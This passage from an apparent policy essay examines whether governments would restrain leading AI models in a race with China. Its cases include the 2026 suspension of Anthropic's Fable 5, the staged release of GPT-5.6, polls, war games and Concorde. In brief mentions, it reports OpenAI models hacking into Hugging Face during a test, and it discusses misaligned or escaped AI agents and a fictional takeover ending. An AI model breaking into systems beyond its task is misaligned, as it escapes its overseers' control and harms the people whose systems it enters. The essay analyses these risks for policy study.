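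Two weeks of testing strengthened Anthropic's case. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in playing down the problem. However, it says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged both the original and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

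The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June, described by Cybersecurity News (2026), rests on several undertakings by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and report them;
- to work with the government on how it releases current and future models;
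- to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

The department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered government testers early access to its most capable models, help from its staff and a share of its computing power.

The government obtained a change to Fable 5 as well as promises. The model came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

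### GPT-5.6 for approved customers

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the government also approached OpenAI. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told his staff that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

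OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan report that, in practice, it sent the government the names of customers and received feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. The company accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a full release.

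OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but its main competitor had just lost two models in one evening. Techopedia also mentions a reported call in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval. Such a call, from the official who had signed Anthropic's letter, would have left OpenAI little choice.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. The government then cleared the full release, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

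The delay may not have hurt OpenAI much. The company had planned for human testers to spend another two weeks attacking the model before the full launch. GPT-5.6 had also not reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking danger on OpenAI's scale. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

### A secret review scheme

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), they finished on time and showed the result to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta on 4 August. The White House did not publish the document, and those at the meeting could not scan or photograph it, so companies have had to work partly from memory.

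The public knows about the framework mostly through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August says that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The last rule could slow development a little, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, when most of the training is finished and staff may have been using the model for months.

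The scheme exempts models that anyone can download, though officials told companies that they were considering including such models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The scheme has even less influence over Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

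Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that secret, voluntary rules could not govern such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's rules. The two complaints are compatible, because secret rules can be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still let officials favour one company over another.

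Some companies have taken part in early reviews. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The most revealing case was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began its public rollout on 3 September. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's best models and meaningfully approximated artificial general intelligence (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). It was the first model at the Critical level for hacking that OpenAI had released widely (WBAP, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out*, 2026). OpenAI had paused it a month earlier because it triggered the company's safety protocols (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026).

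In June the government held back a model below OpenAI's highest danger level, and in September a model at that level reached the public. Officials may have privately asked for better safeguards, decided that defenders needed the model quickly, or lost interest in holding models back. The reviews are secret, so outsiders can't tell which.

A week after Astra's launch, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It also had no process for companies to tell the public about harm a model causes before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying, "you know what I mean".

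### How severe each act was

| Act | Degree of restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | None that binds a company, though it invites a delay | No end date |
| Directive of 12 June, as written | Restricting who may use a model | 18 days |
| Directive of 12 June, in effect | Stopping deployment | 14 days for the first approved users of Mythos 5, about 18 for users of Fable 5 |
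| Terms of 30 June | Attaching conditions | No end date |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Restricting who may use a model and delaying its full release | 13 days |
| Reviews under the framework | Delaying release, if the company agrees | Up to 30 days for each model |

None of these acts ordered a company to stop developing a model. The directive of 12 June was the only one that amounted to a halt, and that was because of how Anthropic carried it out.

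### Did a promoter stop a leading model?

The June directive is the best evidence so far for the view that governments will use their power over AI. Three weeks after the president refused to endanger America's lead, his Commerce Department cut off what Anthropic described as a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at its latest funding round, reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, did not protect the two models that evening. Nor did the lead that Anthropic claimed for Mythos 5 over every other model in finding and exploiting software flaws.

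The evidence of danger was also thin, if Anthropic described it correctly. Officials acted first and then spent two weeks examining the evidence, whereas the pessimistic argument predicts that a government will hesitate while the danger is uncertain.

The main objection is that the US government may not have meant to stop the models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The government could have expected a shutdown, since online services can rarely tell Americans from foreigners, but no public document shows that it did.

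Even if officials did not intend to stop the models on the first evening, their conduct over the following weeks shows that they were willing to leave them off. American customers had done nothing wrong, and the department could have let Anthropic serve any who could prove their citizenship. It took two weeks to readmit a few organisations and 18 days to readmit everyone else.

The government got a frontier model withdrawn without a new law or a court order, and the company complied within hours while publicly disagreeing. The Commerce Department relied on export control law. The June order's promise about licences did not prevent this, because it says only that one section of the order does not authorise them. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

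### Did it only keep the technology from foreigners?

The wording of the directive supports this reading. It named foreign nationals, invoked national security, and relied on an export law. When Lutnick announced the models' return, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He was using the word to mean agreement with a country's interests, not in the technical sense used for misaligned models.

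The sequence in which the models returned is also consistent with officials fearing the wrong users more than what the underlying model might do by itself. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and could do more damage, yet it returned five days earlier, to American organisations that the government had approved. Officials who feared the model itself would have had no reason to trust it more with fewer safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise said it lifted the order because it had reassessed the "diversion risk", the chance that a product ends up with people who should not have it.

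The directive did not restrict training, but it may have slowed Anthropic's research by barring foreign employees from the company's best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that such orders would persuade Chinese-born researchers to return to China, which would hurt America in the AI race.

But the bureau had just approved large sales of advanced chips to China, which made keeping technology from foreigners an odd priority. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, mocked the government for allowing chip sales to China while keeping Britain from using American models. If Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration, the order did not keep that ability from China.

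American customers also had to wait for approval to use GPT-5.6, so nationality does not explain its treatment either. Officials hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Fear of misuse by anyone, but especially by foreigners, explains both cases better than fear of foreigners alone.

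### Was it a grudge against Anthropic?

Many people in the industry suspected that the directive was retaliation against Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to drop two limits on the use of Claude. David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, had accused it of being "woke" and of using fear to win regulation that suited it. The directive arrived without details, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although Anthropic found that it could do the same things. The suspicion was plausible, as a federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute.

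The government's treatment of OpenAI counts against the view that it restrained Anthropic because of their quarrel. Within two weeks it also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, for the same kind of reason. From 26 June to 1 July, the general public could not use the newest models from either of the two leading American developers. If the government had wanted to hurt Anthropic, it would have done better to let OpenAI launch freely and take Anthropic's customers.

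Revenge also doesn't easily explain how the suspension ended. Anthropic was allowed to offer its models worldwide again, on terms that mostly extended work it was already doing with the government. By its own account, it had spent ten weeks helping officials develop the approach behind the June order. The suspension also came from the Commerce Department, which got on better with Anthropic afterwards than the Pentagon did.

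Still, the government did not treat the two companies equally. It made a request to OpenAI and negotiated with it before its launch, but sent Anthropic an immediate legal order on a Friday evening. Timing may explain the difference, because Fable 5 was already public when officials heard about the bypass and GPT-5.6 was not. But the government could have telephoned Anthropic first, as Lutnick reportedly did with Altman. So hostility may explain why officials acted so abruptly, even if it does not explain why they acted at all. Ball could not tell whether he was watching "lawfare" against one company or extreme caution about security.

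Anthropic's own warnings may well have contributed to the government's intervention too. The company had held back the first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company which keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. But OpenAI gave Astra its highest hacking rating in September and released it anyway, so a developer's warning is not enough to make the government stop a model.

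Fear of misuse best explains the interventions as a whole. It fits the stated reasons, the treatment of both companies, and the order in which the government restored access. It does not explain the release of Astra, unless safeguards or a secret review had satisfied officials.

### What would have been a true test

The summer's events fell short of a full test in three ways.

Officials worried that people would use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to break into computers. A new classifier could deal with the bypass in Amazon's report because the company knew which behaviour to block. Nobody can write a similar filter for a misaligned model without knowing what the model is trying to do. In July, OpenAI confirmed a case closer to misalignment, in which its models hacked into the company Hugging Face during a test. The framework that the White House presented in August did not require a public report of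 such an incident or a pause in training.

**No foreign rival stood to take the lead.** While Fable 5 was unavailable, Americans could use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older Claude models, and OpenAI was about to launch a better model. Anthropic lost sales, but the United States lost little of its advantage over China. The Commerce Department therefore took almost none of the risk that a leader faces in the formal models, and it did not have to consider how Beijing would respond. The decision would be harder if no other American company could match the model and a Chinese competitor were a few weeks behind.

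**The halt was short and did not stop training.** If the United States led China by three months, stopping all frontier training for 18 days would use up a fifth of that lead, and stopping it for six months would more than erase it. The June directive used up very little, because Anthropic could keep training new models while it negotiated. Officials also had a clear way to end the suspension, by accepting a better filter and a list of promises. If a model's aims were in doubt, they might have no clear way to end a suspension, and they would have to resist pressure from customers and investors for much longer.

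A government could pass one part of this test and fail another, for example by withdrawing a misaligned model for a few weeks but giving in when a rival announced a better one. The power that the Commerce Department reserved on 30 June would help only with the withdrawal. Export controls can keep a model off the world market and away from foreign staff, but they would not normally stop American employees from training its successor, so officials who wanted a complete halt would need another law.

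## What leaders, publics and players of simulations say they would do

In the second half of 2026, people who build frontier AI asked governments to slow the industry down, a request companies seldom make. This led politicians to say publicly how they weighed the danger of AI against the danger of losing to China. Pollsters have asked the public related questions, and researchers have asked them of players acting as governments in simulated crises. This evidence is weaker than the suspension of Fable 5, because nobody gives up anything by making a statement, answering a poll or playing a game.

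### The companies ask for a brake

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. They asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, a request similar to Carlsmith's proposal to "build the brakes".

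Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September, warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He called for AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and for negotiations with authoritarian states such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers buy when they race, thought the risks were overblown.

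Amodei said that one company slowing down would not be enough. Companies face a trust dilemma much like the one between states, because a company that stops alone loses customers and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump answered the next day, at his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rule he would support. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports him saying that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who, he said, were talking about things that would not happen. A day later he called the idea of robots taking over the world a hoax. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard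 the country needed was a strong and smart president.

In his answer, Trump values winning very highly and rates the danger as very low. In the worked example from the formal models, a leader who puts the chance of disaster below about 9% should deploy even if the rival is certain to stop. A Chinese promise to stop would therefore matter little to a leader who holds Trump's stated beliefs. Evidence that the danger was real might change Trump's mind, but he had already dismissed the people most likely to bring it to him.

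David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Superville and Tang report that he wrote that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. He also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that burden newer competitors, and suggested that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

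The charge of capture is hard to dismiss. Amodei's supporters all run large companies that could afford to comply with strict rules, so their agreement doesn't refute it. But Sacks's advice doesn't address the reason the executives gave for wanting a government to act. A voluntary agreement would not bind companies that refused to join, and competitors who agree to hold back products may also break American competition law. The advice is also hard to reconcile with Trump's position. Sacks said he would support a company that chose to slow down, but if America must not slow down, it hardly matters whether the companies or the government make that decision.

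Leaders in Congress sounded more worried than the president but took no more action. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called AI safety a top priority and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, but he did not want to lose America's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow the pace of development and complained that Republican leaders had sent members home for the rest of September. Superville and Tang note that neither offered concrete steps. Garekar describes some loose proposals, including a ban on superintelligent AI, but no firm plan.

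In November, Amodei described what a law might contain in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a risky training run, the most severe of the five degrees of restraint and one that export controls do not provide. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

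Even a moderate restraint like the 90-day waiting period could use up America's whole lead over China, if that lead were three months and Chinese developers did not wait too. America would lose the same amount of time again with each much stronger model. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Congress had not passed any of the plan by early December.

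### Xi Jinping and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Xi Jinping has sounded more cautious than Trump. He said at their Washington summit in September that AI must develop under human control, and repeated this in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts him with Trump, who had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

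Xi has less to lose from caution than American leaders do, because China's best models trail America's. A slowdown in both countries would hurt China less, and one that bound only America would help China catch up. Xi may be sincere, but a Chinese president who did not fear misaligned models would also have reason to make the same speech. Chinese officials also use the word "control" to cover political content and foreign suppliers.

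The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led a first discussion during trade talks in New York in September, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. After the Washington summit that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, for which it is Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

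They left the difficult parts for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the November session might settle:

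- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to;
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave a list that only partly overlapped with this one. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up the direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

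It is doubtful whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves during an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. Neither government had publicly reported a session by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

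Trump told the television network NBC that he and Xi, who met in Shenzhen, both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism. On the same day Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that America opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

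The second principle is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement would extend the idea to conventional war. But Bessent described its scope in two ways, once as any military decision and once as only major military actions.

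Human involvement can also mean very little. Palantir's technology chief claims that one person can plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, which would mean about 14 seconds of human involvement per strike. An army could satisfy the principle without giving up any of the speed that makes AI attractive. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

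The incident channel could still matter, because a leader that fears a model has little reason to stop if it thinks its rival sees no danger. A Chinese warning about an escaped model would show Washington that Beijing had seen the danger too. But Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin column, argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

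### Andy Burnham's compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to AI that improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

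Burnham has more to gain from such an agreement than Trump. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but no British-owned company competes for the lead in frontier AI, so a compact would mostly restrain other countries' companies while giving Britain influence over them. Burnham has been slower to act at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. Waiting for the G20 to agree may take a long time, particularly while one member's president opposes global rules.

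The proposals and agreements of late 2026 ask for very different degrees of restraint:

| Proposal or agreement | Strongest restraint | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None yet, though its tools could slow development | Request to the American government |
| Amodei's November plan | Stopping development of a risky model | Proposal for a law |
| Incident channel | None | Agreed, with no public rules for its use |
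| Humans in military decisions | A condition on use | Bessent's account of an agreement |
| Burnham's compact | Conditions such as disclosure and independent checks | Proposal to the G20 |

The head of a company asked for the strictest restraint. Governments had agreed among themselves only on a condition, and their own agencies would judge whether they were meeting it.

### What the public says

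In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

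Respondents could call for caution in answering these questions without giving anything up. A respondent can think that AI is moving too fast and still object to withdrawing the American model that is ahead of China's. Some earlier polls did mention a drawback. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on US competition with China, asked whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked the same year whether anybody should build superhuman AI. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful approach and being the first country to get extremely powerful AI.

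| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Americans | Threat to human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI | 64% against it until proven safe, or against it altogether |
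| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,000 US adults | Safety rules or speed | 80% for rules even if slower, 9% for speed even with fewer rules |
| AI Policy Institute, summer 2024 | US voters | Careful approach or being first | 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats for the careful approach |

The wording of the last poll weakens its apparent finding that Americans would accept losing a race. It described the careful approach as one that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who mainly feared China could choose caution. Gallup's question is fairer, but it was about slower development, which is not the same as losing the race. None of the five polls included the question that would test premise 4: whether the government should withdraw the best American model for six months, on uncertain evidence of danger, if a Chinese model would then take the lead.

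Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. If Chinese opinion follows the Asian pattern, Xi faces less public pressure to slow down than Trump does, and the Chinese public has fewer ways to apply it.

### Has opinion changed policy or votes?

Americans favored restraint well before 2026. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in August 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Since then, the federal government has required developers to report safety tests, repealed that requirement, and made reviews of new models voluntary. The repeal suggests that public opinion did not control policy.

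One reason may be that few people have voted on the question. AI did become a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but Superville and Tang describe voters worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. Trump kept supporting data centres while candidates of both parties distanced themselves from them. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI with a plan for safety, protecting children and job losses, which again places the risk of a misaligned model among several more immediate concerns.

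The Republicans lost ground in the November elections. Trump was also dealing with a stalled war with Iran and a trade dispute that hurt farmers, so the result can't show how many votes AI changed. He may have been responding to the voters or being polite to his host when he spoke more favourably of guardrails in Shenzhen than he had in September. The Georgia commissioners who lost their seats over electricity bills in 2025 remain a clearer case of voters punishing officials for something connected with AI.

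The new Congress will give a better indication. Jeffries said in September that Congress should act to slow the pace of development, and his party will be better placed to write a law from January 2027. But the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

### What players do when they act as governments

In simulations, people make choices as well as give opinions. The longest-running simulation of an AI race is *Intelligence Rising*, which the British charity Technology Strategy Roleplay organises. Teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. Over several turns that represent years, they invest in research, decide how much to spend on safety, and bargain with or spy on each other. Facilitators decide the outcomes.

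*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. Weak cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams could steal models instead of building them. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The organisers concluded that good outcomes almost always require cooperation between players who begin with strong reasons to compete.

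These findings fit a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma, because the players looked for agreements and then had trouble trusting them. But the findings come from the facilitators' experience, so they describe recurring patterns and do not measure how often a leading team stopped.

RAND, an American research institute that has run war games since the Cold War, has studied a later stage of the problem. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario of its *Infinite Potential* exercises (2025), players act as senior officials advising the American president. Cyberattacks disrupt essential services and kill people, and the officials have to respond before they know whether the culprit is a foreign state, a terrorist group or AI agents acting without human direction.

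The players' response depended mainly on whom they blamed. An attack by a hostile state calls for deterrence and perhaps retaliation, while escaped agents have to be contained, which may require help from other countries, including rivals. If officials blamed China for the actions of a misaligned model, they could turn an accident into a war and leave the model running. This gives the US-China channel a more practical use than general discussion, because China could quickly deny responsibility for an attack, though the US would still have to decide whether to believe it.

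The players in this exercise faced a system that had already done harm, and most governments would want to stop such a system. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how governments would treat a model that has harmed nobody and keeps its owner ahead of a rival.

An older RAND game is relevant to the military principle from Shenzhen. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues had teams play the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a future crisis with many autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players could run into this danger without believing in misaligned AI, which may be why two governments that agree on little else could endorse human involvement in war.

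The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has come closest to studying the case of a model that could beat a rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) ran about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing the scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, an American company finds signs that its best model is misaligned while a Chinese competitor is only a couple of months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, the committee continues for fear of China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the model and builds a safer one.

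Both endings are fiction, and the exercises behind them don't provide a count of what players chose. The second ending still illustrates what a halt would take. The American government gives the leading company other American companies' compute, so the company can slow down and replace its model while the country keeps its lead. A government could do this only if it had legal power over the whole industry and was willing to use it on short notice.

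### How far the games can be trusted

People who volunteer for a simulation about AI risk may worry about it more than a typical minister does. They also know that organisers are unlikely to run a game in which nothing goes wrong, which probably raises their estimate of the danger and makes a pause more attractive than it would be in a real cabinet meeting. The game also leaves out some reasons to oppose a pause, because no player has promised voters a data centre, owns shares in the developer or has spent months using the model without trouble.

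Other features push players towards recklessness. A game lasts a few hours, so there is little time to build trust or inspect a rival's data centres, and players face no real consequences for losing a simulated city. Some want to see how the race ends. Facilitators also have to decide in advance how dangerous the AI is, which a real government would not know. Cautious teams will look wise or timid depending on how likely the facilitators make disaster.

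### Where statements, polls and games agree

Company heads, much of the public and many simulation players would accept restraint if others did too. Amodei asked for companies to slow down together, and the players of *Intelligence Rising* sought agreements. Even Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September, endorsed undefined guardrails when he could do so together with Xi. This is some evidence that not everyone in the race wants to win regardless of the consequences.

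Leaders, publics and players disagree about what to do when the other side can't be trusted. Trump says he would keep developing AI. Pollsters seldom ask about this case, and players of *Intelligence Rising* often drift back into racing when an agreement weakens. The games therefore support the pessimistic argument more than the polls do, and they are probably the better guide, because players who stop can see a rival move ahead.

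Crises also seem to influence players more than warnings do. Unexpected events redirected games of *Intelligence Rising*, and the American government suspended Fable 5 after researchers demonstrated a specific way around its safeguards. Amodei's plan would require a government to block a training run on the basis of a risk assessment, before anyone could demonstrate what the model would do, and no government has yet agreed to that.

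## States that abandoned technologies they had promoted

Governments have abandoned technologies after funding them for years, sometimes while a rival continued. This counts against the pessimistic argument that money, dependence and fear of a rival will keep a sponsor going. The strength of this evidence depends on why each government stopped, because governments can much more easily give up a project that has begun to look useless than one that still looks likely to give them a lead.

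### Two supersonic airliners

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan American said it would buy Concorde, which Britain and France were developing. The American aircraft would be faster and carry about twice as many passengers. The government agreed to pay at least three-quarters of the development cost, and Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966.

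The main problem with the American supersonic airliner was noise. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, causing more than 1,200 sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. An airliner that had to slow down over land would lose many of its best routes. In 1969 a panel of presidential advisers led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the programme. President Nixon kept the panel's report secret and asked Congress for more money. He argued that people would soon be flying in supersonic airliners anyway and the only question was whether America would build them. Boeing, the trade unions and the senators from Washington state, where Boeing built its aircraft, also wanted to continue.

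Their opponents, led by Senator William Proxmire, objected to subsidising fast travel for the rich. Some scientists had also begun to warn that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted to stop the funding, and six days later the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The government had spent about $1 billion without completing an aircraft. In May the House tried to revive the programme, but Boeing wanted at least $500 million more to restart it, and the Senate refused again.

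Concorde had the same noise problem and worse economics, because it carried only about 100 passengers. A new British government wanted to cancel it in 1964, but the 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause, and ministers feared France would sue for damages. British ministers considered cancelling again in the early 1970s, when Britain needed French consent to join the European Communities. France wanted Concorde partly for prestige. The two governments had expected to spend about £160 million and had spent more than £1 billion by the time Concorde entered service in 1976. Pan American and TWA dropped their options to buy it in 1973, and only the two countries' state-owned airlines ever flew it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them.

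Economists use "Concorde fallacy" as another name for the mistake of continuing a project because of the money already spent on it. Britain's decision to continue with Concorde was not simply that mistake, because cancelling would have meant paying damages and starting a quarrel with France. By 1971 Britain and France also had less competition to fear, because the Americans had withdrawn.

The United States lost little by abandoning its supersonic airliner. Boeing's 747, which entered service in 1970, carried more than three times as many passengers as Concorde and sold far better. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers for only seven months. Congress could not be sure of any of this when it voted, but it already had good reason to doubt that the American aircraft would make money.

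### Biological weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1942. By the late 1960s the army was storing bomblets and spray tanks full of anthrax and other agents in refrigerated bunkers in Arkansas. An archived version of the encyclopedia article *United States biological weapons program* puts the budget at $300 million a year when the programme ended, but another version gives $38 million for 1966. The larger figure may include chemical weapons.

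Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programme, according to the National Security Archive. That October, National Security Council staff wrote in a top-secret summary of the options that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict and control, retaliation with them would take too long, and they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Agents that only made people ill might help against a poorly defended country, but only if the United States used them first.

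Every agency except the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research on biological weapons. Nixon agreed and renounced the weapons on 25 November 1969. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered an annual review of the remaining research. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

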